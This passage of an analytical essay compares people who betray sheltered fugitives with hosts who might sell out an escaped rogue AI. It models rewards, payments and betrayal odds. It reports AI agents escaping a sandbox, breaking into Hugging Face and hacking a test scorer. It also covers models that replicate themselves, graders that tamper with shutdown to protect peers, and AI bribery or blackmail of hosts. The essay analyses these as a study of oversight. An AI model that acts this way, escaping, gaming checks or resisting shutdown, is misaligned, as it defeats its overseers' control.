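Guzmán López confirmed the main points when he pleaded guilty to drug charges in Chicago in December 2025. The court record does not name the man he kidnapped, but the date and the flight make the man's identity nearly certain. According to the record, Guzmán López hoped that delivering him would count as cooperation and help himself and his brother Ovidio, who was in American custody. Prosecutors said that the government had neither requested nor approved the kidnapping, and that neither brother would receive credit for it. Guzmán López could still get a sentence shorter than life by cooperating in other ways.

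In the Mafia model, Guzmán López had a high q and a very long J. A cash reward was of little use to him while the United States was also seeking his arrest, but a shorter sentence was very valuable. Zambada had some success in avoiding the police and ignoring the danger from strangers, but he could not avoid all of his partners, who had the most reason to hand him over in exchange for leniency.

Guzmán López reduced the danger to himself by surrendering on the same flight, but this did not protect the people he left behind. Fighting broke out between the two families' factions in Sinaloa that September and has killed more than a thousand people. An insider who sells out a client may therefore need his relatives and allies to leave with him, which makes the plan harder to keep secret.

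### The offer to Maduro's pilot

American prosecutors charged Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with drug trafficking in March 2020, and the State Department offered $15m for information leading to his arrest. It raised the reward to $25m in January 2025 and $50m that August. The Associated Press later reported that an American agent had spent more than a year trying to recruit Maduro's pilot, promising to make him rich if he flew Maduro somewhere the United States could arrest him. The pilot refused, even after the reward reached $50m.

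American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Reuters and the New York Times, citing unnamed people who knew about the operation, reported that the CIA had a source close to Maduro who helped to track his movements. The reporting does not establish who the source was, why they helped, or whether they received any of the $50m reward. It is therefore evidence that someone near Maduro informed on him, but not that the reward persuaded them. Nobody delivered him for money in almost six years, and the United States needed a large military operation to take him, even with help from inside.

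### What keeps insiders quiet

An informer's family can face retaliation even when the informer is safe. After the deaths of Saddam's sons, al-Zaidan left Mosul, where gunmen later killed his brother, according to 2004 press reports. Under American law, the secretary of state can protect people who receive rewards and their immediate families (statute copy released by the Brennan Center for Justice, 2023). Italy gives its witnesses security, housing and an income, and Buscetta lived in the United States under a new identity.

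Threats also lose their force once somebody has carried them out. Buscetta's enemies in the Mafia had killed two of his sons and several other relatives before he began to talk. He had less to protect by staying silent, and he wanted revenge. Escobar's murder of his partners had a similar effect on the men who worked for them.

Doubt about payment is harder to remove, because the American reward system gives officials so much discretion. Ordinary police rewards can also be slow. Newsday reported after the arrest of Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing an American insurance executive in 2024, that most require a conviction, which can take a year or more. An insider who needs to leave the country tonight cannot wait that long. Powell's quick approval of the $30m therefore probably helped reassure later informers, although that case required no trial because both men were dead.

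Leniency for price-fixers is more dependable. Since 1993, the first applicant has received immunity almost automatically, and Dumas-Emard (2011) notes that courts have enforced the government's promises. But a Justice Department memorandum on paying corporate whistleblowers states that it gives nobody an enforceable right. Guzmán López had even less assurance, because he delivered Zambada before he knew what prosecutors would give him.

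Claiming a reward can also expose an insider's own crimes. A guard who knows the client's address may have to explain how he learned it. One answer is to let him find out what the state will offer before he gives his name. The Justice Department's *USAO-DC Whistleblower Non-Prosecution Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes a pilot programme in Washington that lets a person first provide information anonymously, directly or through a lawyer. He eventually has to identify himself to get an agreement that prosecutors will not charge him. While they are deciding, they can accept his information under a proffer agreement, which typically limits how they can use his own statements against him.

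The state may have to offer more in such an agreement when the client is wealthy. *Optimal Accomplice-Witnesses Regulation under Asymmetric Information* (Piccolo and Immordino, 2012) shows in a theoretical model that the more a crime is expected to earn, the more the state must concede to make an accomplice talk. A generous offer can also attract liars, who may accuse innocent people or deliberately mislead investigators, and the state may not discover this until after the client has moved. Paying only when a tip leads to the client keeps the state from paying for false tips, but an honest insider then gets nothing if the police bungle the raid.

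## How much could a protector gain by selling a rogue AI?

An escaped AI may be able to pay for the computers and power it needs, and for people to tolerate it. Once governments discover it, though, some may be frightened enough to offer its protectors more than the $50m that the United States offered for Nicolás Maduro, which was an unusually large reward for one man. If so, the protection would be most likely to fail just when the AI needed it.

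*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives a fictional version of this. Copies of an advanced model, which governments have been using for cyberwarfare, rent computing power from several cloud companies. One company notices a group of accounts paying in cryptocurrency for unusually heavy workloads and realises the customer may be an AI. The authorities would probably confiscate the system and pay nothing if the company reported it, so the company, or one of its employees, copies the model weights and sells access to them on the dark web.

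The cloud company in the story never agreed to shelter an AI, but it faces the same choice as a protector who did. It sells the AI to people who want to use it, and a government that might have wanted the AI shut down never gets to bid.

The story is an argument about incentives, and its forecasts have not been very accurate. Ånestrand forecast about 100,000 rogue AIs operating by November 2026, while Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted three major incidents by that September in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. Each step of the argument therefore needs its own evidence.

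### Would an escaped AI need protectors?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that test the abilities an AI would need to spread without help. The AI would have to get its own weights, install itself on other machines, obtain money or computing power, and stay on those machines for a long time. AISI tested five leading models. They could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of places with simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to set up copies that kept running. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

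Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing themselves and keeping their access.

These weaknesses would give an AI a reason to buy protection. If it can earn money but can't show a passport or keep a server for long, it could pay somebody who can do both. The need may not last, because an AI that learned to do these things itself could manage with fewer people.

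AISI warns that its tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents and that the models it tested would be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. Those models are more than a year old, so newer ones presumably do better. The tests also measure what a model can do when asked, so they provide little evidence of whether an AI would try to survive on its own or pay people to help.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents will involve strangers in their work. SecurityBrief UK reports that during cyber tests at AISI, agents tried to contact real people with messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. These agents were trying to trick people, whereas an AI looking for a protector would need to make a deal with someone who knew or suspected what it was.

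### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems before their developer noticed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI, from 8 July the agents reached the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online and used them to break into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

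The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and on 21 July it publicly took responsibility (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI gave the records of about 1,300 agents to two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic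 scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

The incident supports the premise that AI agents can break out, use other people's computers and go undetected for days, but it gives little support to the argument's other premises. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's summary describes stolen credentials and break-ins, not a model setting itself up somewhere else. Nobody was sheltering the agents for pay, and no government had to offer anyone money because OpenAI could contain them once it knew what was happening. A market for an escaped AI would exist only if its developer could no longer switch it off.

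Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person and obscures other important issues. The objection is fair here, and these events are weak evidence that AI systems will ever become clients.

### How badly would governments want it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that loses control of a highly capable AI endangers every other state. They expect governments to sabotage dangerous AI projects in rival countries, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also describe how a rogue AI might behave like North Korea, which has made billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The AI could copy itself to scattered data centres and use stolen money to pay for larger projects.

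A government that would consider bombing a data centre should be willing to pay a lot to avoid having to, but the protector may get far less than the government's maximum. China got the Kokang leaders mostly through pressure, and Syria expelled Öcalan for little more than the end of a Turkish threat. If governments are as frightened of a rogue AI as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, they may give the data centre's owner an ultimatum instead of offering to pay.

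The reward would probably be highest where threats against the protector are least effective. A government might have to pay well if it did not know which building the AI was in, or if the protector was a nuclear power. It might also pay to avoid the delay and publicity of a confrontation.

A protector's gain would depend heavily on whose AI it sold. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the July break-in would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had been responsible. The actual political response was milder. Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, reports that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation.

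Governments already care who can use the strongest models. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls that forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the government lifted the controls entirely by the end of the month. The episode shows that a government will accept some commercial damage to restrict a model, at least for a few weeks, but not how much it would pay an unknown seller for one.

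### What could the protector receive?

Cash is the easiest part to estimate, because the United States has offered rewards for similar criminals. It has offered up to $15m for information about LockBit, a group that locked victims' files and demanded ransoms, and up to $10m each for the leaders of two similar groups, Hive and BlackCat, according to Security Boulevard. An AI that did the same damage might attract a similar reward, and one that could help make biological weapons might attract much more.

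Immunity could be worth more to the protector of an AI than to the protector of a human. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that nobody can prosecute software. A trafficker who is caught takes most of the blame, but if police find an AI in a data centre, they can arrest only the people who built, released or housed it. American law punishes unauthorised access to computers with up to 20 years in prison, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the protector knew enough to be guilty.

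If the protector is a government, it could ask for favours such as an end to sanctions, a trade agreement or the computer chips that richer countries refuse to sell it. These could easily be worth more to it than any cash reward, just as good relations with China were worth more to Myanmar's army.

The protector might also take the AI's own money. If an AI keeps the access codes for $20m in cryptocurrency on the protector's machines, he may be able to copy them. That would add $20m to his reward, and he could collect it without finding a buyer. So an AI that earned more to pay its protectors better would also give them more to steal, unless it could keep its savings out of their reach.

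Finally, the protector may be able to copy the weights and use the copy himself or sell it, whereas Escobar's partners could not have put him to work for someone else.

The weights would lose value as rival models caught up. Geo News reports that freely available Chinese models were close to the best American ones in some respects by July 2026. If anybody can download an equally good model six months after the escape, nobody will pay much for the escaped one, so a protector who planned to sell the weights would have a reason to sell quickly. The reward for Khun Sa, by contrast, did not fall as younger traffickers learned his business.

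### Buyers who would shut it down and buyers who would use it

Buyers who want to stop the AI could include the government of the country it came from, states it had attacked, and the company that built it, which might also want to keep its technology from competitors. These buyers need to know everywhere the AI is running. A protector who knows about only one data centre can't tell them that, so they may hold back part of the payment until they are satisfied that they have found any others.

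Other buyers would want to use the AI. A rival government might use it for research or hacking, and a criminal group might use it for fraud. Hendrycks and colleagues note that militaries want the same abilities that make AI hazardous, and they urge states to protect model weights from theft by terrorists and other dangerous groups. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) quotes US Senator Jim Banks, who says that adversaries are working quickly "to steal our most sensitive technology". Such buyers need only one working copy and may not mind if the AI is still running elsewhere.

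Having both kinds of buyer should raise the price, because the protector can get them to bid against each other. He could also secretly sell the weights to a foreign government and then report the AI to the police. A buyer who wants the AI gone would suspect this and offer less, since they can't easily check whether he has kept or sold a copy.

Selling the AI to someone who wants to use it may not be a betrayal, because the sale doesn't have to harm the AI. If a government buys the AI, gives it better computers and lets it pursue its own plans in return for some work, the AI has changed protectors. Russian intelligence may have had a similar arrangement with the hacker Evgeniy Bogachev. The sale does harm the AI if the new owner confines it, alters it, or deletes it once the work is done.

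### What the AI would have to pay

The earlier inequality gives the monthly payment the AI would have to make to match a reward for betraying it. Suppose sheltering the AI costs the protector nothing, betraying it brings him no losses, and d, the monthly discount factor, is 0.95. The payment must then be at least 5 per cent of the reward. Matching a $50m reward, like the one for Maduro, takes $2.5m a month. Matching a hypothetical package worth $1bn, including immunity and diplomatic favours, would take $50m a month, though no government is known to have offered anything close to $1bn.

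| Total reward | Monthly payment needed if d is 0.95 | Monthly payment needed if d is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| $15m | $0.75m | $3.75m |
| $50m | $2.5m | $12.5m |
| $1bn | $50m | $250m |

The last column matters because discovery would probably lower d. A protector who knows that several governments are searching for his client can't expect many more payments.

Before it is discovered, a rogue AI could pay very little for protection. Suppose a data centre makes a profit of $50,000 a month from an AI that it takes for an ordinary customer. At a d of 0.95, this business is worth $1m, and the owner has no reason to give it up because nobody is offering anything for the AI. Once a government announces a $50m reward, the owner could gain fifty times as much by selling. The AI could respond by raising its payments, but suddenly offering fifty times the usual price would all but reveal what it is.

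A successful criminal business could afford the smaller of the two rewards. Payments of $2.5m a month come to $30m a year, about one and a half times what al-Qaeda is thought to have paid the Taliban. Paying $50m a month, or $600m a year, would use up all the money that passed through the Bai family's frauds and casinos, about $4.1bn, in less than seven years. Nobody has shown that an AI could earn either amount without its developer's help, since AISI's tests measure success at tasks, not monthly income.

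The sums in the table are also too low, because the AI must pay for the computers and electricity it uses and may have to pay more than one person. If ten technicians each know enough to claim the $50m reward, keeping all of them loyal costs $25m a month.

### When a more skilled AI can pay more

The main problem with the argument is that the skills that would make an AI valuable to a buyer would also help it compensate its protectors. An AI good enough at hacking to frighten governments could probably steal a lot of money, and one that could do valuable research for a buyer could also do it for its protectors.

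If d is 0.95, the protector keeps the AI as long as the reward is no more than twenty times the monthly payment. Suppose an AI can pay $1m a month and governments offer $50m for it. The reward is fifty times the payment, so the protector sells. Now suppose a more capable AI can pay $10m a month. The protector keeps it if governments offer $100m, which is ten times the payment, but sells it if they offer $1bn, which is a hundred times the payment. The outcome depends on whether the reward grows faster than the payments as AI systems improve, and nobody has evidence on whether it does.

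Some skills would frighten governments more than they would help an AI earn money. For example, knowledge of how to design a dangerous virus would be difficult to sell, and trying to sell it would attract attention. A protector could therefore collect a very large reward for handing over an AI that has such skills but earns no more than an ordinary fraud gang. Skills such as programming, by contrast, bring in money without alarming anyone.

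Cash rewards may also grow slowly, because governments have budgets and rules, such as the American cap of $25m on most rewards. An AI with enough money can raise its payment to a protector overnight.

A buyer who wants to use the AI may also have to compensate the protector for losing its work. If the AI does $1m worth of work a month on the protector's machines and he receives all of it, keeping the AI is worth $20m to him. A buyer with identical machines can't profitably offer more than that. But a government with large data centres might get $20m worth of work a month from the same weights, which would be worth $400m at the same discount factor, so there would be a wide range of prices that both sides could accept.

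This suggests that small hosts would be more likely than large ones to sell to users. A poor country with one modest data centre could make more by trading a powerful AI to a richer country than by running it. A government with many advanced chips and its own uses for the AI might refuse every offer. In Ånestrand's story, many countries ban people from helping rogue AIs, but some welcome the extra labour.

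### Is anyone offering a reward?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no government that offers money or immunity specifically for reporting a rogue AI. A government might make such an offer in secret, or hurriedly create a programme after an escape. Until a government does, a protector has to guess what he would receive. If he thinks he has only a one-in-ten chance of collecting $50m, the reward is worth $5m to him, and the AI can match it by paying him $250,000 a month instead of $2.5m.

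Existing American programmes are poorly suited to such a case. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1m. But its cases concern violations of securities law, and an AI hidden in a data centre may not have violated any. The Justice Department can pay a share of the assets it seizes in corporate misconduct cases, and those assets might in principle include an AI's cryptocurrency. But it pays only people not involved in the crime, so a technician who had knowingly taken the AI's money would get nothing.

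AI companies pay for reports of faults in their own products. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that covers cases such as hidden text hijacking an agent. The harmful behaviour has to be reproducible at least half the time, which makes sense for a faulty product but not for an AI that has already escaped. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google pays up to $30,000 for faults that include "rogue actions", such as tricking its software into unlocking someone's door. An AI could match that sum by paying its protector $1,500 a month for 20 months.

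AI agents can now report misconduct themselves (Euronews, *Got a rogue AI?*, 2026). According to RBC-Ukraine, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set up one such hotline, which an agent with limited internet access can use by requesting a web page whose address contains the message. RBC-Ukraine does not mention any reward. It also says that a few of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack considered raising the alarm, but none did.

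The main proposals in Congress concern AI companies more than the people who might shelter an escaped AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026), but it was still pending in early November. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two bills introduced after the Hugging Face incident. One would create a testing framework and a voluntary incident-reporting system. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would impose requirements on developers of the most powerful systems. According to the same outlet's November roundup, it is unclear what the newly elected Congress will do about AI.

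A government could make betrayal more attractive by announcing in advance how much it would pay and whom it would forgive. The offer would have to beat what criminals, foreign governments and the AI itself would pay. But a large standing reward would also give people a reason to release an AI, shelter it for a few months and then sell it. The Justice Department's rule against paying participants would remove that incentive, but it would also deny a reward to the protectors who know most. Paying the people who housed the AI but not whoever released it would be a reasonable compromise, although investigators would then have to work out whether they were the same people.

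## How does an AI differ from a human fugitive as a client?

The most important difference between an AI and a human client is probably that an AI can run as several copies. When Myanmar's army handed Bai Suocheng over to China, China had the man it wanted, but a government that buys a rogue AI from the owner of a data centre may get only one copy while others keep running elsewhere. There are several other differences, some of which make betrayal more likely, some less likely, and a few both.

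### Copies

Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but that the finished model can run on a cluster of a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An AI could therefore have many small hosts, meaning anyone whose machines run a copy, whether or not they know it.

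*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, a security laboratory, in which AI agents broke into other machines and started copies there. One agent, based on the freely available model Qwen, left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT cannot reach their own weights, so in the tests they installed Qwen's instead. The researchers gave the machines weak defences and told the agents which ones to attack, so the success rate would be lower outside the laboratory.

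When an AI has copies with many hosts, each host can earn less by selling it out. Suppose a government would pay $100m to be rid of an AI completely. If the AI has one host, he can ask for almost all of that. If it has 20 hosts and the government has to buy out every one, the government can afford an average of $5m each. A host who values the AI's future payments at $20m would sell in the first case and refuse in the second. A buyer who wants to use the AI needs only one copy, but the 20 hosts can undercut one another to sell it.

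But every extra host is another possible seller. If each of 20 hosts independently has a 10 per cent chance of selling in a given year, the chance that at least one sells is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). For this to fall to 10 per cent, each host's chance of selling would have to be only about 0.5 per cent.

An 88 per cent chance of at least one betrayal a year would be a disaster for a fugitive, because one informer is enough to get him caught. The AI would lose two of its 20 hosts a year on average, and it can survive this if it finds two replacements. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that all 20 sell it out in the same year is negligible.

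The hosts may not decide independently. A public reward would tempt all of them on the same day, and an ultimatum to one government could affect every host in its territory. In the extreme case, either all 20 sell out the AI or none does. The chance of losing at least one host then falls from 88 to 10 per cent, but losing one means losing all of them. An AI whose hosts are all in one country, or all depend on one go-between, is therefore in much the same position as an ordinary fugitive.

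One sale can also make others less likely. Suppose a government can afford to buy two copies a year and always finds two willing hosts. Each host still has a 10 per cent chance of selling, but it is now certain that somebody will sell. The AI could also make further sales less likely by raising its payments to the remaining hosts whenever it lost one.

A panic among the hosts seems more likely than either extreme. After the first seizure, the other hosts may expect the police to come for them next, and they would rather be paid informers than defendants. If each of the remaining 19 hosts becomes 30 per cent likely to sell out the AI within a year, the AI should expect to lose about six more in that time.

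### What the first seizure reveals

The risk to the other hosts depends on what investigators find on the first machine. Copies that share money or work are likely to leave records of one another. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident showed how large numbers of agents could pool information and build on one another's discoveries. The agents in that incident also left investigators a long record of their messages.

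In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught a malicious agent using a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers captured the agent's full set of instructions, which included about 74 tools. Criminals ran this agent, so it was not a rogue AI, but capturing one copy showed how any other copy with the same instructions would behave.

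Investigators could also question a captured copy of the AI. Under interrogation, an associate of Saddam Hussein gave away his hiding place. A human prisoner remembers each failed attempt to make him talk, but a commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that humans can wipe an AI's memory and run the same experiment again. Investigators could try a hundred different offers on the same copy, each time as if it were the first.

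A copy might accept such an offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib, who argues that a powerless agent with no cooperative options can only be uncooperative. If he is right, leniency could persuade a captured copy to inform on the hosts and the other copies, as it persuaded members of the Sicilian Mafia to inform.

An AI might also try to protect other AIs. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model had to grade another model that would be shut down if it scored badly. Some graders inflated the scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or moved the other model's weights to a different server, although nobody had told them to prevent the shutdown. The experiments did not offer the graders anything for informing on the other model, so they do not show how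 strong an incentive such loyalty would withstand.

Even a government that finds every host the AI has paid may not have found every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI systems in data centres is relatively straightforward, but that it is much harder once they have spread to personal computers, where tracking them down could be "effectively impossible". *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged the servers and took a few months to secure everything else. They agreed afterwards that they had lost, because the AI was still hiding on a few computers.

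The exercise shows only what its players found plausible. An AI confined to a few small computers would presumably earn much less, so it might be unable to pay new hosts. Still, a copy of the AI can survive in circumstances where a human fugitive would be in prison. So although having many copies makes betrayal more likely, it also makes the AI more likely to survive one.

### Services

A protector who loses a trafficker's money can often replace it with another trafficker's. An AI might do work that he can't get any other way, such as programming for a government whose own experts have left the country. A buyer would then have to compensate him for losing the work as well as the money. The Kokang families had a similar advantage while they held part of the Chinese border for Myanmar's army.

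Some people already find a particular model hard to replace. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that about 13 per cent expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o. One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Yet these users could turn to GPT-5 or a competitor's model, and a protector could also switch to another model once others caught up with his client.

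The protector might also confine the AI and force it to work only for him. Suppose an AI runs on 100 of his servers, using 40 for work that earns him $400,000 a month and 60 for its own purposes. If he confines it and makes it work for him on all 100, he could get $1m a month without finding a buyer or sharing a reward. He earns more than before as long as the confined copy works more than 40 per cent as well as it used to. But it might refuse to work, or do the work badly in ways he could not detect.

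This kind of betrayal is hard for an AI to foresee. A fugitive may notice that the guards have left, but an AI running on its protector's machines gets much of its information through them. One commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* asks how an AI could verify that humans had released it as promised. The commenter thinks that different kinds of information could still make the AI more or less confident that humans would keep their promise, and that cooperating might sometimes be worth the risk.

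The protector has reason to distrust the AI too. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* argues that humanity should not let an AI become superintelligent in return for a share of the future, because the AI would not honour the deal. A protector should be equally sceptical if the AI promises him a fortune in ten years. He has less reason to distrust monthly payments, because the AI must keep making them for as long as it needs him. But the more capable the AI becomes, the sooner it may be able to do without him, which lowers his d and makes selling the AI out more attractive.

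A protector is therefore less likely to sell an AI that provides him with services, at least while nobody else can supply them. But the services also give him a reason to seize the AI for himself, which he would not have with a client who only paid cash.

### Threats

Threats worked for human clients as long as people believed that somebody would carry them out. Threats also worked against them, as when González Calderoni answered Félix Gallardo's death threat with one of his own. An AI has no family to threaten and no body to imprison. Its protector can threaten to switch off the copy he has, but this threat is weaker if other copies exist.

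The AI could threaten to expose the protector, because it may have records of everything he has taken. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI could get into camera feeds and private communications to blackmail its opponents. The AI's threats might also remain believable after the protector betrays it. A captured trafficker's gunmen may be looking for a new employer, but the surviving copies of an AI may have the same aims and records as the copy the protector sold.

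Suppose betrayal could bring a harm that the protector would pay $20m to avoid. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a captured trafficker's men will inflict it, L, his losses from betrayal, is $2m. If he thinks the chance is six in ten for an AI with surviving copies, L is $12m. With a reward of $50m, a d of 0.95 and no cost of shelter, the lowest monthly payment that keeps him loyal is $2.4m for the trafficker and $1.9m for the AI. The AI's more believable threat lowers the payment by only about a fifth.

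A buyer can weaken a threat of exposure by offering the protector immunity, since his crimes can then embarrass him but not send him to prison. The AI's surviving copies may also have little reason to carry out the threat. Revenge helps them only if other hosts hear about it, and attacking a man under police protection gives investigators another chance to find them.

Escobar's threats eventually drove his associates to hunt him, because his death would end the danger to them. A host who gives up one of a rogue AI's 20 copies still has to fear the other 19, so he might stay obedient. But if he believes the buyer can find all the copies at once, he has the same reason to join the hunt as the survivors of the Galeano and Moncada organisation had. These are only inferences from human cases, because no public report describes an AI threatening someone who sheltered it.

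### Secrecy

Noriega's officers knew whom they were protecting, but the owner of a data centre may think an AI is an ordinary customer. Other hosts may not know they have a customer at all. The agent that Symantec caught searched the internet for exposed AI services and used their computing power at their owners' expense, without the owners knowing. Such hosts cannot choose to sell out the AI, however large the reward.

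Secrecy gets harder to keep as the number of hosts grows. If each of 20 unwitting hosts has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the AI in any month, the chance that at least one notices within a year is about 91 per cent. The AI then has to deal with someone who never agreed to shelter it.

This person is freer to report the AI than an accomplice is. He has probably committed no crime, so he does not need leniency, and a rule against rewarding participants would not exclude him. The AI also has no record of him accepting a bribe. He might instead cancel the account, leaving the AI free to look for another host.

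A host could also keep quiet, like the cloud company in Ånestrand's story, because he expects the authorities to confiscate his machines without compensation. A government could remove that fear by promising to pay for seized equipment. Making the promise in advance would help, because each payment he accepts after learning the truth makes him more complicit and gives him more to lose by coming forward.

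A host who does not know the AI is there cannot sell it out. Once the host finds out, they are probably a greater danger to the AI than a well-paid accomplice would be.

### Proof

Police can identify a captured fugitive by his fingerprints. Someone selling an AI has to convince the buyer that it is the escaped model and not an ordinary one. The developer could compare the weights with its own file, if it was willing to help and the AI had not altered itself since escaping. Even a perfect match would not prove that this copy had escaped, because a thief could have taken the same file from the developer.

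A large reward would also attract people who were honestly mistaken. In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence was behind a series of computer failures, although Mullin was 98 per cent certain they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration's failure was linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase's to a software bug and Microsoft's to insufficient network capacity. If ordinary faults can start such rumours, a government offering $50m would have to sort through many false reports to find a real one.

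Showing that no copy remains is harder still. Barnett, writing about countries that need to reassure one another that a dangerous model is gone, calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". Even if a developer had shared the weights with only a limited group, he writes, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. A protector who has broken the law and betrayed a client is presumably even less likely to be believed than a government.

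This doubt lowers the price. Suppose a government would pay $100m to end the AI permanently and nothing for any lesser result, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the protector has the only copy. It should offer no more than $40m. If it also waits a year before paying, to see whether the AI reappears, that offer is worth about $22m to a protector whose d is 0.95. A protector who expects $20m from keeping the AI would gain only about $2m by selling.

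But a government may be willing to pay for less than the AI's complete elimination. It could learn from the first copy how the AI earns money and who else is sheltering it, which might be worth $30m even if other copies survive. The government could pay for this information immediately and add more for each further host it finds. The difficulty of proving that the AI is gone therefore makes betrayal less likely mainly when the buyer will pay only if the AI is eliminated.

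### Fear and sympathy

A protector who is frightened enough of his client may betray him without being offered a reward, as some of Escobar's associates might have done. People have broader reasons to fear an AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. A data-centre owner who believed this might call the police even if there were no reward.

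But he would share this danger with everyone else. Escobar's associates benefited directly from his death, but an owner who reports one copy of an AI risks retaliation himself, while other people get most of the benefit. He may prefer to cancel the account and hope somebody else reports the AI.

Other people might protect an AI because they care about it. About 27 per cent of the posts in Lai's sample expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion. OpenAI restored the model within days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

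The users' success did not last. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, but the protesters did not control the servers, so they could only ask. They also risked very little, whereas someone who shelters a rogue AI may go to prison. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, which may not represent other users.

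Some people go further and act on an AI's behalf. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes Reddit users who post messages for AI personas that claim to be sentient and promote a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral". The author's comments below *The Rise of Parasitic AI* report 115 recorded cases and a guess that the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

It is less clear why these people help the AI. The essay suggests that the AI has given many of them an inflated sense of their own importance. One reader suggests that they may believe they are giving humanitarian aid to a fellow sentient being, and another thinks the ideas start with the humans and the AI only amplifies them. The motive matters if someone offers them a reward for betraying the AI. A person who believes he is saving a life may refuse any sum, as the Taliban's leaders refused to give up bin Laden. A person who mainly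 wants to feel important could also get that from helping the police.

An AI would need only a few sympathisers with suitable computers, so it may not matter that most people would refuse to help. But a sympathetic owner has employees, and a technician who does not share his beliefs can still report the AI. Sympathy and hostility could also spread at the same time, as in Ånestrand's story, where a few million people campaign for AI rights while some protests against AI draw more than 50,000.

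### Which differences matter most

Copies probably matter most, because they also make threats more believable and proof harder. Their value to the AI depends on whether they stay loyal to one another when any of them could bargain with investigators. If they would inform on one another, each copy would be another insider who could betray the AI. Nobody has tested whether copies stay loyal when an AI is outside its developer's control.

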